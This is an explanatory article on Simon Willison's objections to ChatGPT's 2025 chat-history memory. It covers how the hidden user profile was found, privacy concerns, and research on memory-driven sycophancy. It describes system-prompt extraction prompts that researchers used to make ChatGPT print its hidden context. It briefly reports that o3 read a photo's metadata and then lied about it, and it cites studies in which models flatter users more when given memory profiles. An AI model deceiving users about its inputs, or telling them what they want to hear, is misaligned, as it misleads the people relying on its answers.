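# Simon Willison's objections to ChatGPT's memory feature

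## How ChatGPT's memory worked before and after April 2025

Since 2024, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has had memory features that carry information about a user from one conversation into later ones. At first ChatGPT kept a list of short notes, which the user could read and delete. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI extended the memory to everything a user had discussed with ChatGPT. The software developer Simon Willison objected to the change in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, published on 21 May 2025. He complained that he had lost control over what the model read before answering, that the memory had spoiled one of his experiments, and that ChatGPT had compiled a detailed profile of him.

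Willison co-created Django, a widely used framework for building websites, and wrote Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data. He also tests language models and posts his prompts and the results on his blog. His subjects in November 2026 included a Qwen model running on his laptop and a mysterious beep that he tracked down with help from Claude, Anthropic's model.

### Why a new chat used to start blank

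A model's context is all the text and images it receives when it produces a reply, including material the user does not see. Part of this hidden material is the system prompt, which the provider places before the user's first message. In ChatGPT, the system prompt contains instructions on tone, the current date and descriptions of the tools the model may use.

The model is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between calls, and each reply depends only on the model and its present context. In *Training is not the same as chatting* (May 2024), Willison compared a language model to a function in a computer program that takes in text and returns a continuation. A chat seems continuous because the application sends the whole transcript again every time. When the user types a third message, the model also receives the first two messages and its replies to them. Pressing "new chat" drops that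 transcript, and nothing else remains because the model's files do not change while people use it. Willison quoted Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, who described tens of thousands of servers loading the same file.

People had told Willison that they had spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to "train" it, and he called that a waste of time because each new chat started blank. If a model kept making obvious mistakes, or refused a reasonable question for some odd reason, he thought starting a new chat might help, since the cause was probably in the transcript. He treated whether OpenAI trains later models on users' conversations as a separate question, which he thought no outsider could settle.

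### The notes of 2024

ChatGPT first carried text about users from one conversation to the next in July 2023, when OpenAI introduced custom instructions. Users write all of this text themselves, describing who they are and what answers they want, and ChatGPT adds it to the context of every conversation. Willison's *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* reproduces the accompanying text, in which OpenAI told the model that the user's description was irrelevant to 99% of requests.

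Saved memories came next, and the model wrote them itself. OpenAI began testing the feature on 13 February 2024 with a small portion of its free users and subscribers, as it announced in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the feature launched on 29 April 2024 for everyone on the $20-a-month Plus plan outside Europe and Korea. Free users had it by September.

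Willison examined the test version within a day. He asked ChatGPT to show him everything in its context from the words "You are ChatGPT" onwards, and the model printed its system prompt. In a post that shares OpenAI's title, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (14 February 2024), he described what he had found. Together with later accounts, it gives the following sequence:

1. The system prompt includes a description of a tool named "bio", with an instruction to write there whatever the model wants to keep.
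2. During a chat the user types, say, "remember that I am vegetarian", and the model sends a short note to the tool.
3. ChatGPT stores the note, with its date, in a list that belongs to the account.
4. In later conversations ChatGPT copies the list into the system prompt, under the heading "Model Set Context".
5. The user can open the list in the settings at any time and delete notes one by one.

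The model stays stateless, and the application adds text to its prompt. Willison called the design "delightfully simple". In May 2024 he described it as a "relatively simple prompting trick" and mentioned that ChatGPT displayed a notice whenever it added a note. A year later he objected to the new system but not to the old one, which he said "still kept me in control".

That control was mostly the ability to inspect and delete memories, and users had much less say over what ChatGPT saved. Columbia Journalism Review reported on a study of 2,050 saved memories from eighty people, in which the system had created 96% of the entries on its own and only 4% at the user's explicit request. Small tests by Eric Hayes, a start-up engineer, suggest that its choices were hard to predict. *How ChatGPT Memory Works* (Hayes, 2025) reports that typing "I'm a software engineer" produced a new memory, while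 "I'm a climber" produced one only after Hayes put "Remember that" in front of it.

The notes also became outdated. Shlok Khemani, who spent a year reverse engineering the memory of several chatbots, gave an example in a 2026 conference talk, *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System*. ChatGPT was still adding to his conversations a note that he was going to Bengaluru, even though he was on stage in San Francisco. Users had to delete such notes themselves, and Khemani counted that burden among the design's main flaws.

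### The change of 10 April 2025

The April 2025 update kept saved memories and added a second setting, "Reference chat history", which brings information from past chats into new ones without the user asking ChatGPT to remember it. Plus and Pro subscribers received it first. It reached the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein on 8 May, turned off by default. Elsewhere, OpenAI turned it on automatically for Plus and Pro subscribers who had memory enabled, but not for those who had already opted out. On 3 June, free users began to get a lighter version that drew on recent conversations for short-term continuity. When Willison published his post, the people affected were paying customers, and most of those outside Europe had never chosen whether to use the feature.

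OpenAI described the new material as "insights" that ChatGPT gathers from past chats, without explaining how it gathered them or when the model received them. Willison first guessed that ChatGPT used retrieval, in which software searches stored text for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the context. The other possibility was a summary written in advance and added to every new chat. Retrieval should add little or nothing about the user when the question is unrelated to past chats, but it should find a forgotten conversation from last year if the user asks about it. A prepared summary would add the same material every time, and the model couldn't use anything the summary omitted.

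### What Rehberger found

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, also expected to find some kind of search. He described his investigation in May 2025 in *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, on his blog Embrace The Red. His method was similar to the one Willison had used the year before. He asked o3, then one of OpenAI's newest models, for an outline of its own system prompt with a count of the items under each heading. He then had it list the sections one at a time, and repeated the process on a second account. He found five more sections below the saved memories.

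| Section | What it held | Entries he saw |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant Response Preferences | Inferences about how the user likes answers, such as a taste for structured formats | 15 |
| Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights | Summaries of recurring subjects, some going back to 2023 | 8 |
| Helpful User Insights | Facts such as name, profession and city | 14 |
| Recent Conversation Content | The time, a short title and the user's messages from each of the latest chats | About 40 |
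| User Interaction Metadata | Subscription plan, device, screen size, local hour, models used | 17 in a browser |

The section on recent chats contained everything the user had typed but none of ChatGPT's replies. Rehberger suspected that including the replies would have added too much data and increased the risk of passing on errors or hostile instructions. Each entry in the first three sections had a confidence label, which Rehberger said was always "high".

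A model's printout of its own context is imperfect evidence because models make things up. Rehberger found that this model's outline mentioned three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened, and that the model sometimes listed items from the lower sections as saved memories. His second account provides more persuasive evidence. He had hardly used it until a few weeks before, and its outline had no topic highlights and only "Nothing yet" under user insights. A model inventing a profile would more likely have filled those sections in.

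Rehberger then tried to make ChatGPT find old conversations. He asked three times about a very specific subject that he had discussed once, a year or so earlier, and none of the answers showed any trace of that conversation. He hedged his conclusion because he had made only three attempts, but the results agree with the printouts. They also clarify OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT could now reference all past chats. On his reading, all of them could contribute to the profile, the summary of the user that ChatGPT compiles, but only the latest forty or so supplied any wording.

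Because of this work, Willison dropped the retrieval theory and called the feature "yet another system prompt hack". He also ran a prompt shared by another user, Wyatt Walls, and got back a long profile of himself covering topics from database design to pelicans. The profile's section headings prove little because the prompt already contained them, but details such as the age of his account in weeks and the build number of his phone's ChatGPT app are stronger evidence.

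### Later evidence on retrieval

Hayes partly disagreed. In Hayes's tests, ChatGPT could quote the user's messages word for word if they were up to about two weeks old. It could only summarize older material or couldn't recall it at all, and it reproduced its own past replies badly whatever their age. Hayes inferred that ChatGPT had a searchable index of messages with a two-week limit and a separate store of "user insights" with dates and confidence levels. The insights closely match Rehberger's sections, but an index may not be needed to explain the results. A list of the latest forty chats, with only the user's messages, would produce the same pattern, and a fairly busy user's last forty chats could easily cover about two weeks. Hayes had considered whether recent messages were included in the context, but rejected the idea because printouts from other tests did not show the complete history.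 Rehberger's printouts did show a list of recent chats containing only the user's messages.

Khemani's September 2025 findings agree with Rehberger's on the main points, including that the recent-conversation section contained only the user's messages. However, Khemani described these as "selected" messages, while Rehberger had seen all of them. Willison quoted Khemani's finding in *Claude Memory* (2025) and was relieved. He still started fresh chats when a model got stuck on a bug, and had feared that memory would carry the bad reasoning into the new chat. Because the model's replies were left out, he thought this risk was much smaller than he had expected.

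Rehberger could not determine when ChatGPT revised the profile, but Khemani estimated that it did so every few days. Khemani's own profile had 16 sections and almost 4,000 tokens, the units of text that models process. He, too, had once assumed that chatbots would use retrieval for memory, but he found that in 2025 ChatGPT relied on the prepared profile instead. No outsider could inspect OpenAI's servers, so compiling the profile may still have involved some search.

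The finding that ChatGPT could not search old chats applies only to 2025. On 15 January 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could more reliably find specific details in past chats for Plus and Pro users, and would show the chat it had used as a source. Khemani describes this addition as a search tool that works alongside the profile. In June 2026, OpenAI made the profile partly visible to users.

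### One prompt, three contexts

Suppose a user opens a new chat in May 2025 and types "Suggest a weekend trip." The user and her details are invented, but the layout follows Rehberger's findings.

- **With no memory**, the model receives OpenAI's system prompt and those four words. Nothing in the context comes from her earlier chats.
- **With saved memories**, it also receives her dated notes, for example that she is vegetarian and lives in Seattle. She can read the same list in her settings.
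- **With chat-history memory as well**, it receives a remark that she prefers short answers, a summary of the hiking routes she asked about the previous autumn, and her own messages from some forty recent chats, including one about a sore knee. It also receives the local hour and the type of device she is using.

The third context might well produce the best suggestion, a gentle walk near Seattle, but it is far larger than anything she typed. At Willison's rate of three-quarters of a word per token, a profile the size of Khemani's is about 3,000 words, and in 2025 the settings had no page where users could read it. Another person who typed the same four words would give the model a different input, which is why Rehberger warned that one user might be unable to reproduce what another had seen.

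## April and May 2025: the photo test, the dog picture and the argument about control

Soon after the April update, Willison's chat history got into two of his experiments with ChatGPT. In the first he wrote up, on 26 April, he tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could work out where he had taken a photograph.

### The photo test

In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025) explained that he had to turn off all of ChatGPT's memory features before the test so that o3 couldn't "cheat" by using his earlier conversations. He later added that he had to run the whole experiment again after finding that o3 could infer from past chats that he was in Half Moon Bay, on the Californian coast.

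Willison took the photo from a bar's outdoor seating in El Granada, a tiny town just north of Half Moon Bay. It showed a cream-colored house, a white picket fence, two parked vehicles and some hills. o3 spent nearly seven minutes on it, running code to crop and enlarge details such as a license plate. Its first guess was Cambria, about 200 miles away, and its next was "Half Moon Bay–El Granada".

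Photo files often contain hidden data about where the camera was. Willison was confident that o3 had not read this data, because it would then probably not have guessed Cambria first. But in an update, he reported with some embarrassment that o3 also had access to his rough location in Half Moon Bay, presumably for its search feature.

Willison's location may explain why o3 guessed Half Moon Bay second, though it can't explain the first guess, Cambria. The correct second guess is therefore hard to interpret. Willison then tried photos from rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires, using screenshots to remove the metadata, and o3 gave convincing answers for both. So o3 could work out where a photo was taken, even though the original run was not a clean test of that ability.

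Google's Gemini had caused similar trouble, because its answer mentioned Willison's "current location context", El Granada. When he sent the photo through the API, which lets programs call a model directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro confidently but wrongly named a restaurant in Cayucos.

### The dog picture

The other incident happened shortly after the April launch, and Willison described it in his May post. He gave GPT-4o a photo of his dog Cleo sitting on gravel and typed "Dress this dog in a pelican costume". ChatGPT added the costume, but it also added the sea, a flying pelican and a large blue sign reading "Half Moon Bay" in the background.

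Willison asked why the sign was there. ChatGPT replied that it matched the setting of the original photo, that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before, and that the aim was something playful, like a postcard. It offered to make another version, and he told it to "ditch the sign". The second image kept the costume but had no sign or flying pelican, and its background was much closer to his photo. Correcting the mistake took one extra message, and Willison himself called the example "pretty silly".

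Memory is the most likely source of the sign. A model is unlikely to pick such a small town by chance, and the profile that Willison later extracted described him as living there and being fond of pelicans. However, he reported only one run and did not repeat it with memory off. The corrected image can't serve as that comparison, because he made it in the same chat and had asked for the sign to be removed. If GPT-4o had his rough location, as o3 did, it could have added the sign without using memory.

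ChatGPT's explanation is weak evidence too. A model asked to explain an earlier output writes a plausible answer from whatever is in its context. The reply suggests that the model had information about Half Moon Bay when it wrote the explanation, but doesn't establish what produced the sign. In his photo post, Willison mentions a worse case: another user reported that o3 had read a photo's hidden data and then lied about it.

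Repeated runs would have settled the matter, as a hypothetical example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Willison had submitted the same photo and prompt in twenty new chats, ten with memory on and ten with it off. The sign appears in six of the first ten and in none of the others. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if memory made no difference:

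- There are 38,760 ways to choose which six of the twenty runs contain the sign.
- In 210 of them, all six runs have memory on, which gives a probability of about 0.005.
- Counting the opposite extreme, with all six signs in the memory-off runs, doubles this to a two-sided p of about 0.01.

If a sign appeared in three of ten runs with memory on and none of ten with memory off, p would be about 0.21, which is too weak to support a conclusion. With none in the memory-off runs, p would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if at least five of the memory-on runs produced a sign. Willison's location would be the same in all twenty runs, so it could not explain a difference between the two groups.

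### The argument about control

For Willison, the dog picture illustrated a general complaint, which has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's reply depends on everything in its context.
2. Getting good results therefore means choosing carefully what goes into the context. Willison called this "the entire game" of prompting.
3. Saved memories added text to the context, but he could read the notes and delete any that didn't help.
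4. The new profile also adds text, and he could neither inspect it in the settings nor remove single items from it.
5. So he had lost control of the context.

The first premise follows from the way models work, and the third and fourth were accurate in May 2025. Willison's conclusion that the feature "removes that control completely" is too strong. He could still switch the feature off, and users had never controlled the whole context, because OpenAI wrote the system prompt. But he could no longer use ChatGPT's memory and still decide what it contained.

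In July 2025, Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* reported his complaint and OpenAI's position that users have full control over their memories. Samir Ahmed, who led OpenAI's personalization team, said users could delete any memory in the settings, delete the chat it came from, or tell ChatGPT what to remember. Deleting a memory in the settings worked for saved memories, which Willison had never complained about, but not for the profile.

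The argument about control matters in practice only if details from unrelated chats change ChatGPT's answers. Willison feared that his "fondness for dogs wearing pelican costumes" would affect his work, but he gave no example of that happening. Reading his profile reassured him a little. He had worried that an occasional silly conversation would have too much influence, but he admitted that the model had "quite good taste" in what it included.

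Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested how often memories from one part of a user's life distort answers about another. They gave 18 models 200 questions, each with a list of invented memories in the system prompt. They generated three answers to each question and counted a failure if another model judged any of them clearly distorted. The median failure rate was 53%. GPT-4o, the model Willison used for the dog picture, failed on 13% of the questions, and the newer GPT-5.2 failed on 4%.

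These figures overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that provoked failures. When they shuffled the memories among the questions at random, failure rates fell to between a twelfth and a half of their original levels. Although GPT-4o's failure rate was low, it failed to use memories properly in 53 of a separate set of 100 questions that required them.

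Stored preferences can also affect questions that the user never had in mind. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested this with 100 everyday decisions, such as where to put a generator when it rains. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to the model's memory raised the share of answers that left out something critical, such as a warning about carbon monoxide, from 4% to 12% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and from 4% to 14% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Most of these answers gave no hint that anything was missing. A user who had saved that line could at least find and delete it, which Willison could not do with the preferences ChatGPT had inferred for his profile.

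### The argument about research

Willison's second argument was that memory made it harder for him to test models. He wrote that it was hard enough to understand what models can do without "an enormously complex set of extra conditions that can invisibly affect the output". Results from his account now depended on his past conversations as well as the model.

This is why Rehberger warned that users may be unable to reproduce one another's results. He added on Embrace The Red that people's profiles or recent chats may cause the odd ChatGPT behavior they post on social media. Because ChatGPT keeps revising the profile, users might not even be able to reproduce their own results from a month earlier.

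The best evidence that the same prompt gets different answers in different accounts comes from *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025). The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted the same 13 prompts into their own accounts and sent back the answers. The researchers also put the prompts to the same models many times through the API, where the models had no information about any user. When asked to suggest companies the user might like, the models recommended Tesla 93% of the time through the API and 35% of the time in users' accounts. On one medical question with four options, the answers from users' accounts included all four.

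This comparison doesn't isolate memory, because the apps also add their own system prompts and may supply a location. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used only the API and added an invented description of a user. The recommendations varied even more than those from real accounts. Information about the user can therefore cause such differences, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap between real accounts and the API came from memory.

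Changes to the model can also affect results without the user knowing. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, and that it had given too little information about the latest one in its release notes. Someone who repeated the dog experiment a few weeks later, even with memory off, might have been using a different version of GPT-4o.

A tester can avoid the memory problem by using the API, as Willison did with Gemini. Wang and colleagues warn that API results may be a poor guide to what ordinary users see, and they recommend adding simulated user profiles to standard tests. A blank context is right for testing whether o3 can locate a photo unaided, but a test of how ChatGPT behaves for the public has to include memory.

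### Memory and sycophancy

Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, became a public problem for OpenAI two weeks after the memory update. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing that version three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, OpenAI attributed the fault to several changes that had each seemed beneficial separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse "in some cases", but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

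Willison (2025) commented the same day that he had been "very suspicious" of the new memory feature. He thought it might have played a part, though it was "not definitively the cause". This was a fair reading of OpenAI's account, and researchers have since tested the connection directly.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for their normal queries for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no added context, with a student's full conversations, and with a short memory profile based on them.

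| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

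For three of the five models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it was based on. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize that came with the profile mattered more than the facts in it. They could not test ChatGPT's own memory because OpenAI does not offer it through the API.

A larger study by Meta found a smaller effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on about 3,300 messages from invented users and counted agreement only where the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised this agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not explain the increase. All 14 models became more agreeable, by amounts ranging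 from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect in May 2025, but this study provides some, at least for profiles written by researchers.

Another result complicates Willison's relief that ChatGPT did not carry the model's replies into new chats. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) made simulated users express a mistaken belief in one conversation, then tested the model on the same subject. With the full transcript in its context, GPT-5.2 replaced a correct answer with the user's mistaken one in 1.1% of science and medical cases. With three commercial memory systems, which store short extracts instead, the rate was 2.6% to 3.7%. In moral dilemmas, the rate was 5.7% with the full transcript and 18% to 41% with the memory systems.

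Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the extraction step, which tended to keep the user's misconception and lose the assistant's correction. Sycophancy fell when they included the assistant's replies. Leaving those replies out may protect a new chat from the model's earlier mistakes, as Willison hoped, but it can also discard the model's corrections of the user's mistakes.

### The case for recall

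Many people want a chatbot to remember them. In an October 2025 discussion of Claude's memory on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one user described asking a chatbot which windshield wipers to buy. Its memory already included the car's make, model and year and the local winter conditions, so it could reply with a part number. The user accepted that retyping those details would give more control, but valued not having to. Another commenter thought an assistant that remembers preferences and a "clean" model with no history were useful for different problems, and guessed that 99% of ChatGPT's users wanted the assistant.

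Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who led personalization at OpenAI, gave Axios a more serious example. She said she had asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed.

There is less evidence that people prefer the answers memory produces. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment where 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to the person's memories and one without. With ordinary instructions on using memory, participants preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%, and rated the rest about equal. The results varied widely by model. Participants preferred GPT-5.2's answers with memory by 44.1% to 34.9%, but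 preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without it by 59.5% to 30.7%. When the researchers told the models to personalize as much as possible, the answers with memory did worse overall.

The researchers left out questions that depended on an earlier conversation, which probably made recall look less useful than it is. They also selected pairs in which memory had changed the answer substantially, so the percentages don't describe everyday use. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that users will like an answer better because it draws on what they said before.

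Willison called information from former chats "clearly useful in some situations" and noted that the new feature was closer to how many people already assumed ChatGPT worked. But he objected to ChatGPT selecting which conversations to use. He wanted to make that choice himself, in as much detail as he could without it becoming frustrating.

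## May 2025 to early 2026: the stored profile and the privacy objection

Willison could not read his profile in ChatGPT's settings, so he asked the model to print it. OpenAI had told users that they could ask ChatGPT what it remembered about them, but Willison used a more exact prompt, which he credited to Wyatt Walls. It listed four headings and told the model to put all the text under them into raw JSON, a structured data format, "Complete and verbatim". The prompt worked only for paying users who had chat-history memory turned on. Willison discussed extracts in his post and published a lightly redacted copy on the code-sharing site GitHub under his username, simonw (2025).

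### What the profile contained

The printout has 39 numbered entries:

- **Assistant Response Preferences** (10 entries) covers how he likes ChatGPT to answer. He wants precise formatting, dislikes overcomplicated solutions and often asks for recalculations or other sources. Some entries draw on his jokes. He had once asked ChatGPT to act as a raccoon planning a covert whale rescue, and the profile cites this as a sign that he "enjoys gamified approaches to problem-solving".
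- **Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights** (5 entries) summarizes his conversations about software, comic writing, the carbon footprint of AI, politics and science fiction.
- **Helpful User Insights** (12 entries) places him in Half Moon Bay and calls him "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans". It mentions that he cooks and has tested prickly pear syrup. It also records that he spent months in 2024 weighing prices and features for Datasette Cloud, his commercial product.
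- **User Interaction Metadata** (12 entries) gives the age of his account (237 weeks), his phone model and the local hour. Of his last 121 messages, 30 (25%) carry the label "good interaction quality" and 9 (7%) the label "bad interaction quality".

Willison responded to the quality labels with "wow". The profile includes no explanation of whether the labels apply to his messages or to ChatGPT's answers, and no rating for the other 82 messages.

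### The objection

Willison found the amount of detail "extraordinary", especially because he used Claude more than ChatGPT. He granted that credit agencies, Facebook and Google might know a lot more about him, but asked whether any of them had ever released a feature that could turn its data into a profile people could read. As a "power user and context purist", he was "deeply unhappy" that ChatGPT put all of this detail into the model's context without his "explicit permission or control".

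Willison's objection is narrower than many privacy complaints. His post doesn't use the word "privacy", and he did not allege that OpenAI had leaked the profile, sold it or broken any law. He published most of his own profile online, so he can't have been very worried about keeping its contents secret. The blogger marco went further in *We Can Remember It for You Wholesale*, predicting that OpenAI would sell such profiles to employers and health insurers, but offered no evidence. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger guessed that OpenAI had not yet released the feature in Europe because of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which he thought required companies to let people export this kind of information.

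One reply to Willison is that ChatGPT knew these things only because he had typed them. Garimella answers a similar argument about saved memories in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*. A chat history is long and messy, while a memory file is short and edited, so anyone wanting a quick picture of a person's life would choose the file. Details also carry over between subjects, so something a user mentioned while planning dinner can affect a later answer about money. Both points apply at least as strongly to the profile, which put Willison's pricing decisions a few lines away from his pelican jokes.

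The profile gave Willison "a little bit of comfort" because he thought the model had shown good taste in summarizing his sillier chats. For example, the entry that mentions his request for ChatGPT to play a Russian walrus adds that he "always expects practical and actionable content underneath the playful tone". He still objected to ChatGPT using the profile without asking him.

### Bing's hidden profiles

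Willison had already posted a partial answer to his question about earlier products. On 29 April, Willison (2025) quoted Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, on the memory feature of Microsoft's Bing. Parakhin recalled that the team first planned to let users see and edit their profiles, but then learned that people were "ridiculously sensitive". Users protested when they read that they had "narcissistic tendencies", and the team "had to hide it".

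The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves* takes the remark to be about ChatGPT. Willison's attribution to Bing is more plausible, because Parakhin had worked for Microsoft and was describing what "we" had shipped. The Decoder also reports that Parakhin argued with his team until they showed him his own profile, which he said "triggered me something awful".

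If Parakhin's account is accurate, Microsoft compiled readable judgments of its users' characters and then hid them to avoid giving offense. His remark isn't evidence that OpenAI had the same motive, but it suggests that Willison's reassurance might not be typical. Willison's profile was mostly complimentary, crediting him with "strong technical expertise" and calling him "well-informed on political systems". A user whose profile described a narcissist might have been less reassured.

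### Schneier's use of the post

On his blog on 25 June 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted a long passage from Willison's post to illustrate how much information the model "and the company" had about users (Schneier, 2025, *What LLMs Know About Their Users*). He agreed that the amount was extraordinary. He conceded that language models would sometimes get things wrong, but predicted that they would open "a whole new world of intimate surveillance".

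Willison was mainly concerned with what the model read before it answered him, but Schneier, in quoting him, shifted the emphasis to what a company or anyone else could learn about a user. The quotation stopped just before the paragraph in which Willison admitted to some comfort, so Schneier's readers saw a more alarming version of the post. The profile supports part of Schneier's point, since it shows that software can reduce months of conversation to a few pages of readable description, but it doesn't show that anyone used it to watch Willison.

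### How far to trust the printout

Rehberger had warned that a model may invent entries when it prints its context, and marco complained that Willison did not seem to have considered this. The criticism is fair, because Willison published one printout and didn't mention the risk. He could have checked by running the prompt again in a new chat. A model copying stored text should produce nearly the same wording both times, while one making up a profile probably would not.

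Several entries are nevertheless hard to explain as inventions. One summary listed the carbon footprint of orchestras among Willison's interests, and he confirmed that he had compared training a language model with sending a symphony orchestra on tour. The account's age also looks like real data. An age of 237 weeks means the account was opened in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT launched. A model would be unlikely to guess that date, but it would fit an account opened to use OpenAI's earlier models.

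Another usage entry lists Willison as active on 2 days in the last 1 day and 8 days in the last 7, which is impossible as written. The entry may be counting calendar dates, since 24 hours usually include parts of two dates and seven days include parts of eight.

The dates in the profile are less reliable. All the personal insights stop in September or October 2024, although some topic summaries continue to April 2025. Either ChatGPT had not revised the insights for about seven months, or the dates were wrong. David Vandervort, a reader of Schneier's blog, tried the same prompt and found several wrong dates in his own profile, including one off by a year.

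The printout was also incomplete because Walls's prompt left out the section on recent conversations, which contained the user's own messages. That section may well have been more revealing than the four Willison printed.

This way of inspecting the profile soon became unreliable. One of Schneier's readers reported in June that ChatGPT now refused the prompt. Vandervort got it to work in early July, but two weeks later ChatGPT refused another reader, describing the sections as "internal notes" that it could not share verbatim.

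### What 2,050 saved memories contained

Researchers have much better data on ChatGPT's older feature. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026), the study that Columbia Journalism Review reported on, recruited 80 regular users, most of them in Europe and about a third in the United States. The participants got their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI under the GDPR, which gives people a right to a copy of the data that a company holds about them, and donated the histories to the study.

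The researchers searched these histories for messages in which the "bio" tool confirmed a memory update. They matched each confirmation with the note ChatGPT had written and the user's message just before it. This produced 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 participants.

| What they counted | How they identified it | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Notes created without a request | No phrase such as "remember", "save" or "note that" in the user's message | 96% |
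| Personal data | GPT-4o applied the GDPR's definition | 28% |
| Special-category data, such as health or religion | GPT-4o applied the GDPR's definition | 7% |
| Psychological information | GPT-4o looked for seven kinds of mental state, including emotions, desires and beliefs | 52% |

The 96% may be slightly too high. The phrases the paper lists are in English, while 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed requests that were worded differently or made in other languages. However, Garimella found even fewer requests in a larger and more international collection of 12,112 memories from 766 users, where only 0.6% of the memories showed any sign that the user had asked for them. Garimella used GPT-5 to label the memories and cautions that the results may not be fully correct.

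The figures for content are less certain. When two of the researchers labeled a sample by hand, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 74% of the time for personal data and 93% for psychological information. The psychological category is also broad. Almost three-quarters of its entries recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals. Others were much more intimate, such as a note that a user feared failure when making major career decisions.

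GPT-4o classified 77% of the notes as repeating or paraphrasing the user's words, 14% as following logically from them, and 9% as having weak support or none. One user who asked for bands like Nirvana got the note "User likes Nirvana." Some of the apparently unsupported notes may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o was not given.

The health entries conflict with what OpenAI told Axios in February 2024, that it had taken steps to steer ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details" unless users asked it to. Yet 35% of the participants with memories had health information stored. The researchers found 84 notes that users had requested and 151 that contained special-category data. Even if all 84 requested notes contained such data, ChatGPT saved the other 67 without being asked, though errors in GPT-4o's labels could change that number.

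About 65% of the memories in Garimella's larger collection held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. But 23 contained medical records, some with drug names and doses, and two contained working credentials that users had pasted in to get help. Another 703 identified people other than the user, such as children, spouses and coworkers, who had no way of knowing that ChatGPT had stored anything about them.

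### Permission and visibility

The entries that Dash and colleagues counted came from the "bio" tool that Willison had examined in 2024, so they are saved memories and not part of the profile. OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work* explains that saved memories remain until the user deletes them, while details from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what it considers helpful. The study's percentages therefore don't measure how much of a typical profile is personal or psychological. Dash and colleagues also caution that their participants may not represent users worldwide.

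The study qualifies Willison's statement that the older feature left him in control, because ChatGPT wrote nearly all the notes without being asked and users could only correct them afterward. The researchers worked from conversation logs, so they could not tell how often people removed notes through their settings.

Willison's complaint that ChatGPT used the profile without his explicit permission therefore applies to most saved memories too. He accepted those because he could see and edit them, which suggests that visibility mattered more to him than prior consent. His reaction to Claude's memory also suggests this. In September 2025 Anthropic introduced a version for business customers that, like ChatGPT's, automatically compiled a summary of past chats. Willison had not yet used it, but he was glad that users could read and edit the summary, and said this resolved one of his complaints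 about ChatGPT.

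## May 2025 to late 2026: opting out and the controls OpenAI added

When Willison wanted to opt out of chat-history memory, he asked ChatGPT how to do it, and ChatGPT didn't know. He wished that companies would have their chatbots look up such questions in the user manual, though he added that they would need to write a better manual first. Willison eventually found two options, which he listed in his May 2025 post:

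- Turn off the new memory feature in ChatGPT's settings.
- "Archive" a silly conversation to stop it influencing later chats. The user can still open an archived chat from another part of the app.

Willison was reluctant to turn the feature off because he likes to keep his settings close to the defaults, so that he can understand how regular users experience ChatGPT. He mentions the switch in the post but doesn't tell readers to use it. He gives no advice on opting out in his four later posts on chatbot memory, the last from March 2026.

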